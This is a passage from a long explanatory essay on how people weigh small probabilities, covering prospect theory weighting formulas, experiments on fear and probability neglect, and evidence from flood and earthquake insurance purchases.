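Many Labs 2 repeated the kiss study. *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) identifies it as Study 1 of the original paper, whereas the shock prices come from Study 3. Many Labs 2 did not retest the tuition study or the shock study, and FORRT lists no other replication of the paper. The failed replication is therefore strong evidence against the reversal between cash and kisses. It is weaker evidence against the claim about fear, because the kiss study involved a choice and a pleasant prize, while the shock study involved a price and a painful outcome.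 Still, Rottenstreich and Hsee used one theory to predict all three results, and the only one Many Labs 2 tested did not replicate. Anyone who cites the shock prices should treat them as a single unreplicated result and look to later experiments for support.

### Real odours and the problem of putting a price on them

Most of that support comes from experiments with imaginary side effects and prizes. Von Helversen and colleagues wanted an outcome that was unpleasant, harmless and real, so they used smells. They had 60 students in Geneva sniff eight pens with odours such as old socks, sweat, faeces, and sulphur with onions. Each student stated how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a full minute. The students then made 42 choices between gambles with odours and 42 matching choices with money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of each student's decisions, picked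 at random, so the students had good reason to answer honestly.

The students were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with odours than when they gambled with money. This is better evidence than the shock prices, because the researchers matched odours and money for each person and the outcomes could really happen. However, they had to exclude 12 of the 60 students who had not given enough different prices above zero to construct the gambles.

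Earlier experiments with real outcomes had produced conflicting results. Von Helversen and colleagues count four, using lost time, food and electric shocks, that broadly agree with the experiments on imagined outcomes, though the study with shocks had no monetary comparison. In one of the four, Peter Ditto and colleagues offered people a gamble for cookies. Participants who had only read about the cookies were more likely to accept when the odds were good, but those who could see and smell them freshly baked accepted as often at bad odds as at good ones. Festjens and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2018. Michał Krawczyk found that results differed most from those for money with vouchers for a discount supermarket, not with more exciting vouchers for leisure activities, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gregory Berns and colleagues gave people electric shocks and found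 decision weights much like those other researchers report for money. They had no monetary comparison, but their result counts against the idea that the threat of a shock by itself makes people much less sensitive to probability.

A. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that the difference may come from numbers rather than feelings. A $20 penalty is already an amount of money, so people can easily work out that 1 per cent of it is 20 cents. A shock has no monetary value until the participant assigns one, so 1 per cent of it is harder to work out. Somebody asked to price a chance of a shock may name a few dollars whether the chance is 1 per cent or 99. In one of their experiments, people who had first put a monetary value on an item were as sensitive to probability for the item as for money. But the items were consumer goods that few people would have strong feelings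 about.

Suter and colleagues tested this objection by showing half of their participants the price next to each side effect, for example "fever (15 Sfr)". This had no detectable effect on how often they chose the option with the better expected value. Across the experiment, the odds of choosing that option were 2.1 times higher for money than for drugs. The confidence interval for the effect of showing prices runs from a reduction in the odds of about 31 per cent to an increase of about 26 per cent, so the missing prices can explain at most part of the gap. However, all participants had priced the side effects earlier in the session, so the test provides little evidence about people who have never thought of a harm in money. McGraw's objection still has force for surveys about hazards such as nuclear waste and terrorism, which are not presented with prices.

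### Too much fear or too little

The amounts people pay to avoid a shock give a rough idea of the probability at which overreaction turns into underreaction. If the payment rises in a straight line from $7 at 1 per cent to $10 at 99 per cent, and a certain shock is as bad as losing $20, the payment equals the expected loss at a probability of about 41 per cent. People pay too much below that probability and too little above it, though the exact figure is unreliable.

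Both errors can occur in a single choice. A patient who accepts a 99 per cent chance of fever to avoid a 1 per cent chance of diarrhoea reacts too strongly to the unlikely harm and too weakly to the likely one. A government would make the same sort of choice if it banned a technology because of an unlikely disaster and let people rely on something that does moderate harm every day.

The overreaction can be large at very low probabilities. In one recent valuation study, each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death was worth $13.71. By that benchmark, removing Sunstein's smaller arsenic risk (one in a million) was worth $13.71, and removing the larger (one in 100,000) was worth $137.10. Students who read the plain description would pay, on average, about five times the benchmark to remove the smaller risk and 1.4 times to remove the larger. Those who read the vivid description would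 pay about ten times and 1.8 times. The excess relative to the benchmark shrinks quickly as the risk grows. The median student in both groups would pay $100 to remove the larger risk, which is less than the benchmark.

People probably give less attention to probability when the outcome is an unpleasant experience, such as an odour or a side effect, than when it is money. Few people ignore the odds entirely, though, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to fear, because the outcomes also differed in whether they had a price.

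None of the outcomes in these choice experiments was a catastrophe. Experimenters can make a student smell old socks for a minute, but they cannot expose anyone to a real 1 per cent chance that a city will be destroyed. Stronger fear might make people ignore the odds even more. They might also pay closer attention to the odds when far more was at stake, since a student choosing between an imaginary fever and imaginary diarrhoea loses nothing by choosing carelessly.

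## Gambling experiments on small probabilities

People overpay to avoid a small chance of losing money, even though losing money frightens them less than an electric shock does. In the shock study, participants offered five times the expected loss to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a $20 penalty. Any extra weight that fear gives to an unlikely harm is added to this ordinary overweighting, so it helps to know how large the ordinary overweighting is and whether it continues at very small probabilities.

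### The weight of a 1 per cent chance

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured how 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford weighed small probabilities. One gamble carried a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 and a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing. Students chose between the gamble and a series of certain losses on a computer, which used their choices to narrow down the certain loss that each student found as bad as the gamble. The losses were imaginary, and all the students received the same fee for taking part.

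| Chance of losing $200 | Expected loss | Certain loss found equally bad (median) | Decision weight from the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $3 | 4.0% |
| 10% | $20 | $23 | 17.0% |
| 50% | $100 | $89 | 45.4% |
| 90% | $180 | $155 | 77.5% |
| 99% | $198 | $190 | 94.5% |

At 1 and 10 per cent, the median student would give up more than the expected loss to be rid of the gamble. From 50 per cent upwards, the median student would give up less. *Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky had proposed in 1979, explains both results by replacing each probability with a decision weight. The 1992 version calculates the weight like this:

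w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g sets the shape of the curve. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. As g falls below 1, small probabilities get more weight than they should and large ones get less. The median g was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. For a 1 per cent chance of a loss:

0.01^0.69 ≈ 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 ≈ 0.9931

w(0.01) ≈ 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 ≈ 0.040

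A 1 per cent chance therefore influences the choice about as much as a 4 per cent chance should. In the theory, badness also grows more slowly than the loss, roughly as the loss raised to the power 0.88. This lowers the predicted payment to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 from $8 to about $5, which is still more than the $3 the median student gave up. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, the theory predicts about $10, less than the $14 the median student gave up. The experiment had no other gambles with a 1 per cent chance of loss.

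Another result shows the same bend in the curve without any formula. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1990 study in which Drazen Prelec offered people a trade. They could give up one percentage point of their chance of winning $20,000 to raise the prize on another percentage point to $30,000. Most people refused when they started with a 2 per cent chance of winning, but accepted when they started with 34 per cent. The trade is equally good in both cases under the standard theory, whatever the two prizes are worth to someone. A percentage point evidently counts for more near zero than in the middle of the scale.

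### One in a million

Arguments about catastrophe often concern probabilities far below 1 per cent. When the probability p is very small, the formula gives a weight close to p^0.69, so the ratio of weight to probability is about p^(−0.31), which roughly doubles each time p falls tenfold.

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
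| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000072 | 72 |

There is no good reason to believe the last row, which implies that people treat a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as if it were about 1 in 14,000. The smallest probability in the experiment was 1 per cent, 10,000 times larger than one in a million, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5 and 95 per cent. They liked the formula partly because it has a single adjustable number and its curve can bend in the right places, but neither feature is evidence about rare disasters.

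Other formulas bend in the right places too. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, explains how overweighting small probabilities makes lottery tickets more attractive and rare accidents more aversive. The formula he proposed there is:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

With a = 0.767, it gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of 4.0 per cent, the same as the 1992 formula. But it multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by more than 500, while the 1992 formula multiplies it by 72. An experiment that tests no chances below 1 per cent is therefore little help in choosing between them.

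The right multiplier might also be zero. Tversky and Kahneman warned that "very small probabilities can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and they made a similar remark in their 1979 paper. Someone who treats a one-in-a-million risk as zero will pay nothing to avoid it, while someone who takes it seriously may pay many times the expected loss. Insurance experiments do find people split in this way, and a smooth curve fitted to their average would describe neither group.

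### Replications and a curve that moves

At the probabilities researchers have tested, people's tendency to overweight small chances is among the more dependable results in psychology. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options have the same expected loss, but 83 per cent took the certain one. In 2020 a team led by Kai Ruggeri put choices from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern for 94 per cent of the choices, though it was often weaker.

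People seem to overvalue small chances of winning even when the stakes are large. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning a prize at three times its expected value. However, they were stating the price at which they would sell the gamble, and people tend to name higher values when they sell.

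The exact shape of the curve is much less dependable. In 2015 Neil Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris had two groups choose between gambles with prizes of £100 to £500. In one experiment, the first group saw chances of 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 99 per cent, and the second saw chances of 1, 50, 90, 95, 98 and 99 per cent. The weighting curves the researchers fitted to the two groups' choices had clearly different shapes. Some sets of options produced the familiar curve, and others produced its mirror image, in which small probabilities get too little weight.

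Stewart's team had predicted this from a theory that people judge a number by its rank among the numbers they have seen. A 50 per cent chance is higher than four of the other five chances in the first list but only one in the second, so it should seem larger to the first group. *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019) tested the result with 14 new experiments. The team included Stewart and researchers with much less invested in his theory. The fitted curves moved again, but they also moved in experiments designed so that ranks would make no difference. When the team compared people's choices without fitting a model, they found no such effect. Their simulations suggest that fitting a slightly wrong model can make the curve appear to move.

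If Alempaki and colleagues are right, Stewart's experiments are not evidence that people's attitudes to risk change with the list of options. But applying g = 0.69 to rare disasters is still a problem, because the estimate depends partly on which gambles the researcher offered.

### Learning the odds from outcomes

In all of these experiments, the researcher tells participants the probability. People learn many everyday odds from experience, and when they do, they often act as if rare events hardly matter.

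In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave one group of people written descriptions of gambles. Another group saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Sixty-four per cent of those who read the description took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned from the buttons.

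This difference is called the description-experience gap, and one reason for it is that people did not press the buttons many times. They typically made about 15 presses in all, or seven or eight per button. The chance of never seeing a 10 per cent loss in seven draws is:

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of the people who drew seven times would never see the risky button produce a loss, so it would be reasonable for them to choose it. They would underestimate the probability of a loss, but they might give their estimate the right weight. The rest would see a loss at least once in seven draws, which is more often than its true rate. Small samples can therefore make a rare event seem more common than it is, as well as hide it.

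In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies of this kind, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was robust, although it depended on the type of gamble. Sampling error was its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when the outcomes people saw matched the true odds almost exactly. People also seemed to weight experienced and described probabilities differently when they chose between a risky option and a safe one. Deciding whether to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster is a choice of that type.

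### Uncertainty about what a gamble is worth

Prospect theory describes how people weigh stated probabilities but doesn't explain why. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed that people are often unsure what a gamble is worth to them, and that they then give an answer somewhere in the middle. They asked participants to value a gamble and then say how certain they were that this was its worth to them. Less certain participants changed their valuations less as the probability changed, so they overvalued unlikely outcomes and undervalued likely ones more than other participants did. Making the problems more complicated had a similar effect.

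A simple version of this idea treats the decision weight as a mixture of the stated probability and a default answer:

w(p) = λ × p + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is close to 1 for someone sure of their answer and lower for someone unsure. Suppose the default is 0.5 and λ is 0.94. A 1 per cent chance then gets a weight of about 4 per cent, as in prospect theory, but a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about 3 per cent, roughly 30,000 times its probability. This version is much too crude to rely on for such tiny probabilities, but along with the other two formulas, it shows that several curves can agree at 1 per cent and differ by a factor of hundreds at one in a million.

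Enke and Graeber's account also affects whether governments should respect overweighting. Someone who knowingly pays extra for safety may have a preference that policy ought to take into account. But if someone pays extra only because they can't work out what the safety is worth to them, understanding the gamble better should lead them to pay less.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested for this kind of mistake by removing the risk. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 each and the rest were empty. Under the lottery rule, a participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. Under the other rule, which Oprea called a *mirror*, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50. A participant might value the lottery at $4 because they enjoy long shots, but valuing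 the mirror at $4 is a mistake because it involves no risk.

The 184 people in his main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They gave too much weight to the money when only a few boxes contained it and too little when most did, for both gains and losses. On average, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors on mirrors also departed further from expected value on lotteries, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two measures. Only 14 per cent of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

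Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is complicated to value. Arithmetic errors did not seem to be the cause, because he got similar results when he simplified the sums by using four boxes instead of 100. He also found that changing how he asked for a value altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### The dispute over the mirrors

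Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed these data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question about the instructions wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly what they paid out and the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

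Simonsohn also wrote about the dispute on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. He reported that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies by other researchers. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that, for the mirrors, 55 per cent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes. The two critics presumably counted in different ways, but both figures are worryingly high.

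Confusion matters here because careless answers can look just like overweighting. Suppose 20 per cent of participants pick a value at random between $0 and $25, so that their answers average $12.50, and everyone else gives the correct value. For the mirrors worth $2.50 and $22.50, the average answers are:

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50

The average participant now seems to overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although nobody has weighed a probability. The calculation has the same form as mixing a probability with a default answer. An average cannot show whether most people moved their answers slightly towards the middle or a few answered blindly.

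Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that his critics' result depended on using the median. When he used the mean, even the participants who answered every training question correctly showed the full pattern for mirrors. So did the median participant among those who made only one or two errors. He also argued that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that the error rate dropped sharply as they worked through them. About three-quarters of the departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

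The last figure is weak evidence for Oprea's view, because random answers would produce something similar. If a mirror is worth $2.50, 90 per cent of the scale from $0 to $25 lies above the correct answer. Across the four proportions of boxes in his test for overweighting, random answers would fall on the side prospect theory predicts about 80 per cent of the time. Carelessness could also explain why people who made large errors with mirrors made them with lotteries too.

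Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards an even split and so cannot create the pattern. Two such experiments gave conflicting results. Oprea cites a 2023 study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices between lotteries as between mirrors. But Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people took more risk for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they chose between lotteries, but not when they chose between mirrors. How much of the overweighting is a mistake is therefore unsettled.

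The dispute is mostly about what causes the pattern. In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he regards as a description of how people choose. The lowest probability he tested was 10 per cent, so neither side's analysis of his data shows how people treat much rarer events.

### From gambles to catastrophes

People know about most catastrophes only from descriptions, which makes the experiments with described gambles seem the most relevant, but they also have some experience of catastrophes not happening. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent. A person who judges the danger by those eighty years is in much the same position as someone who pressed the risky button seven times and never saw the loss. Experience could therefore make people underrate the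 same catastrophe that a vivid description makes them overweight.

Catastrophes also seldom come with an agreed probability. In a gambling experiment, the researcher tells participants that the chance is 1 per cent, and they have no reason to doubt it. Someone who reads estimates of a catastrophe's probability ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 has to decide what to believe before weighing it, and any inflation at that stage is an error of belief rather than of weighting. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may weigh uncertain events differently from stated odds, citing experiments in which people preferred betting on subjects they knew well to betting on chance devices with matched odds. This makes it harder to predict how people weigh the chance of an unprecedented event that few of them feel they understand.

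When somebody does hold a definite belief, the size of the likely distortion depends on the probability they assign. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome. The 1992 formula gives that probability a weight of about 11 per cent, roughly double. Above about 38 per cent, the weight is smaller than the probability. A 70 per cent chance, the median at the end of the Harvard talk, gets a weight of only 59 per cent. These probabilities are within the range that the formula fits, but the largest loss in the experiment was $400, and Tversky and Kahneman limited their claim about unlikely losses to outcomes that are not extreme.

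Most precautions against a catastrophe would make it less likely without ruling it out. How much someone values such a precaution depends on how far it lowers the decision weight, which changes much faster near zero and near certainty than in the middle. In the 1992 formula, reducing the chance of a loss by one percentage point lowers its weight by 4.0 points if the chance falls from 1 per cent to zero, 5.5 points from 100 to 99 per cent, about 1.05 points from 10 to 9 per cent, and only 0.63 points from 50 to 49 per cent. A person who believes a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance would therefore give the danger as a whole too much weight, but would value a one-point reduction almost correctly. If they thought the chance was 1 per cent, they would value a measure that promised to eliminate it at about four times its worth.

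## Insurance experiments and insurance purchases

How much people will pay for insurance depends partly on how they judge a small probability. Economists call insurance *fair* when its price equals the expected loss. If a house has a 1 in 100 chance each year of suffering $100,000 of flood damage, the fair annual premium is $1,000. According to standard theory, anyone averse to risk should buy full cover at that price and should also accept some markup.

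People who overweight small probabilities should be even more willing to buy insurance. Suppose everyone gave a 1 per cent chance a weight of 4 per cent, as Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula implies. Each homeowner would then pay up to $4,000, and an insurer could double the fair price and lose almost no customers. Because the formula overweights the smallest probabilities most, people should also prefer to insure against a rare, ruinous loss rather than a likely, small one with the same expected loss.

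### Bids of nothing and bids of far too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance over many rounds. In their first experiment, an uninsured participant could lose $4, with a probability that ranged from 1 to 90 per cent, so the fair premium ranged from 4 cents to $3.60.

The researchers cite William Vickrey, the economist who explained in 1961 how an auction can make people reveal what something is worth to them. If the winner pays the highest losing bid instead of their own, nobody gains by bidding low. Someone who values a policy at 50 cents but bids 30 cents will not pay less if they win, and may miss out on a policy that would have cost them 40 cents.

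Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent, some participants bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. This pattern is called *bimodal demand* because a chart of the bids has two peaks.

A person who bids nothing to avoid an expected loss of 4 cents may not care about 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues therefore raised the loss to $40 in a second experiment, which made the fair premium 40 cents. The bids split in much the same way and stayed split over 50 rounds. This tests learning less than it seems to, because a loss with a 1 per cent chance in each round has a 60 per cent chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

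An invented set of bids shows how an average can hide such a split. Ten people bid for insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing $40. Six bid nothing, and the others bid $3, $4, $4 and $5. The average is $1.60, four times the expected loss, which is what a decision weight of 4 per cent would produce. But nobody bid within a dollar of it. Now suppose the insurer sets a price and sells to anyone who bid at least that much:

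| Price | Buyers if all ten valued the policy at $1.60 | Buyers given the real bids |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10 | 4 |
| $0.40 (fair) | 10 | 4 |
| $1.50 | 10 | 4 |
| $2.50 | 0 | 4 |

The average gives the wrong number of buyers at every price. The median is no better, because it is zero, which would imply that everyone ignores the risk.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same split with much larger sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. Multiplying the vague probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay. Worry mattered much more than the perceived likelihood of the loss, although someone who has decided to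 pay a lot may also report more worry.

That is a striking case of probability neglect, but it did not make everyone overreact. Some people make neither error. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* reports a repeated experiment on hurricane insurance in which 63 per cent of participants chose in ways consistent with expected utility theory, though people can make such choices without calculating anything.

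### Rare, ruinous losses and likely, small ones

Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and two colleagues tested the other prediction in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). Contrary to it, their participants bought more insurance against likely, small losses than against rare, large ones.

*To Insure or not to Insure* (Theil, 2000) describes their main game. Participants imagined six urns, each holding 1,000 balls. They lost points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance for one point. The first urn had one blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points, and the last had 250, each with a loss of 4 points. The insurance was fair for every urn, meaning that its price equalled the expected loss.

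Slovic's team offered two explanations. People may ignore any loss whose probability falls below some threshold, or each additional point of loss may hurt less than the one before. Under the second explanation, if losing 1,000 points is only about 440 times as bad as losing one, it isn't worth giving up one point to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss, provided people don't give the chance extra weight.

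The game may also have discouraged insurance against rare losses. The points had no value, and participants were supposed to finish with as few negative points as possible. Someone who leaves the first urn uninsured will, 999 times in 1,000, do better than someone who insures it.

Later studies gave conflicting results. In 1980, Hershey and Schoemaker used money instead of points and found that people insured more against the rare, large losses. Loubergé and Outreville found the same in 1994 when they asked the questions separately and in mixed order, but most people showed no clear preference when the questions appeared together. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a version with money and stated each probability as an average number of losses per thousand. The fair premium was always 100.

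| Probability of loss | Loss in the 1977 game (points) | Loss in Vienna (money) | Vienna students who chose insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 result was an artefact of how the game presented losses and probabilities. He could not say with much confidence which feature was responsible, because the groups he compared came from different studies and differed in several ways.

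The choices in these earlier experiments were all hypothetical. In 2009 Laury, McInnes and Swarthout instead had participants earn $60 in a quiz and then decide whether to insure that money in 18 gambles, one of which would determine what they took home. With the expected loss and the insurance markup held constant, participants bought more insurance against less likely losses. The researchers concluded that if people underinsure against real catastrophes, the low probability cannot be the only reason.

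This is better evidence than the urn game, and it counts against the idea that people generally ignore rare losses. It fits the prediction that overweighting makes rare losses more worth insuring. But if everyone overweighted rare losses, nearly everyone would buy fairly priced cover against them, and four in ten of Theil's students declined it even when they could lose 100,000.

### Floods and earthquakes

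In the late 1970s the United States government sold flood insurance at heavily subsidised prices, and private companies sold earthquake insurance in California for about $2 per $1,000 of cover on a wooden house. Few people bought either, and fewer than 3 per cent of California homeowners had earthquake cover. To find out why, interviewers questioned 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,008 in earthquake-prone parts of California, as Howard Kunreuther (1982) describes in *Decision Making for Low Probability Events*. About half of them had insurance, so the researchers could compare buyers with non-buyers.

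Homeowners' estimates of their own risk did not always match their insurance purchases. Some who put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 had no insurance, while others who put it at 1 in 100,000 had bought a policy. The subsidised flood premium was around $3 per $1,000 of cover. If a flood would destroy everything insured, the first group was refusing to pay $3 to avoid an expected loss of $100, and the second was paying $3 to avoid an expected loss of one cent. Kunreuther suspected that many respondents did not understand probability, so some of these estimates may have meant little to the people who gave them.

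Experience and acquaintances seemed to matter more. Most people who thought the hazard was a serious problem had lived through one, and people who knew someone with a policy were more likely to have one themselves. A man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement in September 1971 and assumed it would never rise higher. He had no insurance when a much worse flood came the following June, and only then decided he needed it. Another flood victim said that people who had once preferred to spend the $60 premium on something else would now pay $600.

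More recent accounts describe a similar cycle. *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, an article on the industry website Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that most homeowners in flood-prone areas buy insurance only after a flood and are likely to cancel it if the next few years are dry. Demand for earthquake cover in California rose after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, but relatively few homeowners there have it today. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites a federal estimate that only 17 per cent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

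Buying insurance after a flood can be sensible, since a homeowner whose house floods has learned something about its risk. Cancelling after a few dry years is harder to defend. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 2 per cent. The chance of three dry years in a row is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 94 per cent at the higher one, so three dry years should hardly change the homeowner's mind.

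Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether forgetting explains these lapses. Royal (2017), in *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, found that people insured less often when they faced the same uncertain risk over many periods, but that they gave recent outcomes no more weight than earlier ones. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw a simulated flood in the fourth round were about six percentage points less likely to insure in the next. They knew that the chance of a flood was always 1 per cent, but some may have felt that a second could not come so soon.

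People who do buy flood insurance tend to buy a lot of it. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) examined the policies of more than 100,000 households. The households chose low deductibles (the part of a loss they pay themselves) and high limits on cover, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Models in which people overweight small probabilities fitted their choices better. But every household in these data already had a policy, so the study leaves out those that bought no insurance, the equivalent of the people who bid zero in the invented auction.

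### Price, disaster aid and distrust

A homeowner may go without insurance for reasons that have nothing to do with how people weigh small probabilities.

Real insurance usually costs more than the expected loss, so a person who is only slightly risk-averse may reasonably decline it. The flood insurance in Kunreuther's survey was subsidized, however, so this is a poor explanation for the low demand. Many uninsured homeowners overestimated the premium, and most did not know they were eligible to buy a policy. People who decline insurance because they are wrong about its price may still be weighing the risk of a flood correctly.

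Homeowners may also forgo insurance because they expect government aid. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, a federal agency approved $1.2 billion in disaster loans, more than $540 million of which victims did not have to repay. Yet most of the uninsured homeowners in the survey expected no federal aid, even when they thought a disaster would cost them a great deal. Kunreuther concluded that most had never considered how they would recover.

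Distrust of the insurer also lowers the value of a policy. If a homeowner thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the insurer will refuse a valid claim, $100,000 of cover is worth at most about $80,000 of reliable cover. It may be worth less, because a homeowner whose claim fails has lost both the house and the premium. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin include the risk of nonpayment among the problems they analyse, and show that probability weighting can predict insurance demand better or worse than expected utility theory, depending on the problem.

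Experiments remove most of these complications. Participants know the price, have no government to rescue them and see the experimenter pay out. Some still bid nothing while others bid far too much, so price, government aid and distrust cannot fully explain the difference.

Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the price. In a simulated flood market with a 1 per cent yearly risk, about 53 per cent of participants bought insurance in the first round at the fair price, and about 43 per cent did when the price was almost three times as high. Most of those who bought at the fair price would probably have paid the higher price too, yet nearly half of participants would not buy even at the fair price, so their valuations must have differed widely.

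### Thresholds of concern

Kunreuther's explanation is that people apply a *threshold of concern*. If they think the probability of a loss is below some critical level, they treat it as zero and do not consider protection at all. If it is above that level, they take the loss seriously and decide how much cover to buy. With a threshold t, the payment formula becomes:

payment = 0, if p is less than t

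payment = w(p) × v(L), if p is t or more

Two neighbours can agree that a flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year and that it would cost $100,000. If one ignores risks below a threshold of 2 per cent and the other ignores only those below half a per cent, the first will pay nothing for insurance. The second will pay up to $1,000 if she weights the probability accurately, or about $4,000 if she gives 1 per cent a weight of 4 per cent. A subsidy will not persuade the first neighbour, who would refuse the policy at almost any price.

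A threshold of this kind would also explain behaviour outside insurance. In the late 1970s fewer than 20 per cent of Americans in private cars wore seat belts, and laboratory studies suggested that one reason was the tiny chance of an accident on any one trip.

Ignoring very small risks is sometimes reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that it takes effort to discover the true probability of a rare event. Suppose that finding out about flood risk takes an afternoon that a homeowner values at $100, and that the homeowner expects to gain at most $20 from a better decision. An unbiased homeowner would then choose not to find out, and to an observer this would look just like ignoring any risk below a threshold.

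But some participants still pay nothing when the experimenter tells them the probability, so they don't have to find it themselves. They may find it tiring to think about the number. That is a good reason to ignore it when the expected loss is 4 cents, but a much weaker one in Schade and colleagues' experiment, where the stakes were large.

Another problem is that thresholds explain the zero bids but not the high ones, which require something more, such as strong risk aversion, worry or overweighting. Because a person's threshold can't be observed directly, it is also easy to claim after the fact that the risk fell below the threshold of anyone who didn't buy. A better test is to find something that should move people across a threshold without changing the risk, and see whether it does.

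### From 1 per cent a year to 26 per cent over 30 years

A yearly probability of 1 per cent can be restated over a longer period. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

Thirty years is a typical length for an American mortgage. A homeowner who ignores any probability below 5 per cent will dismiss the yearly figure but notice the 30-year one, although both describe the same flood risk. Kunreuther had already suggested that insurance agents tell customers about the 22 per cent chance of a flood over 25 years.

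Chaudhry and colleagues tested the idea in six online experiments. In the first, 1,076 participants started each round with $95 and could pay 45 cents, the expected loss, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $45. One participant in every hundred was to play for real money. Some participants saw the chance of loss stated as 1 per cent per play, and others saw it stated as 26 per cent over 30 plays. In the first round, about 58 per cent of those who saw the per-play figure paid to avoid the risk, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those who saw the 30-play figure. When the researchers described the choice as flood insurance, the increase was 15 points. It did not fade over 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred.

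The increase was only about 6 points among people from flood-prone counties, who already bought more insurance than the other participants. Over the whole experiment, people in that sample who saw both numbers bought insurance about 3 points more often than those who saw only the yearly number, and 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year number. The 30-year number therefore had a small effect even on people who could also see the yearly risk.

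The researchers then varied the period:

| Period | Chance of at least one flood | Increase in first-round purchases over the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 16 points |
| 30 years | 26% | 17 points |
| 200 years | 87% | 17 points |

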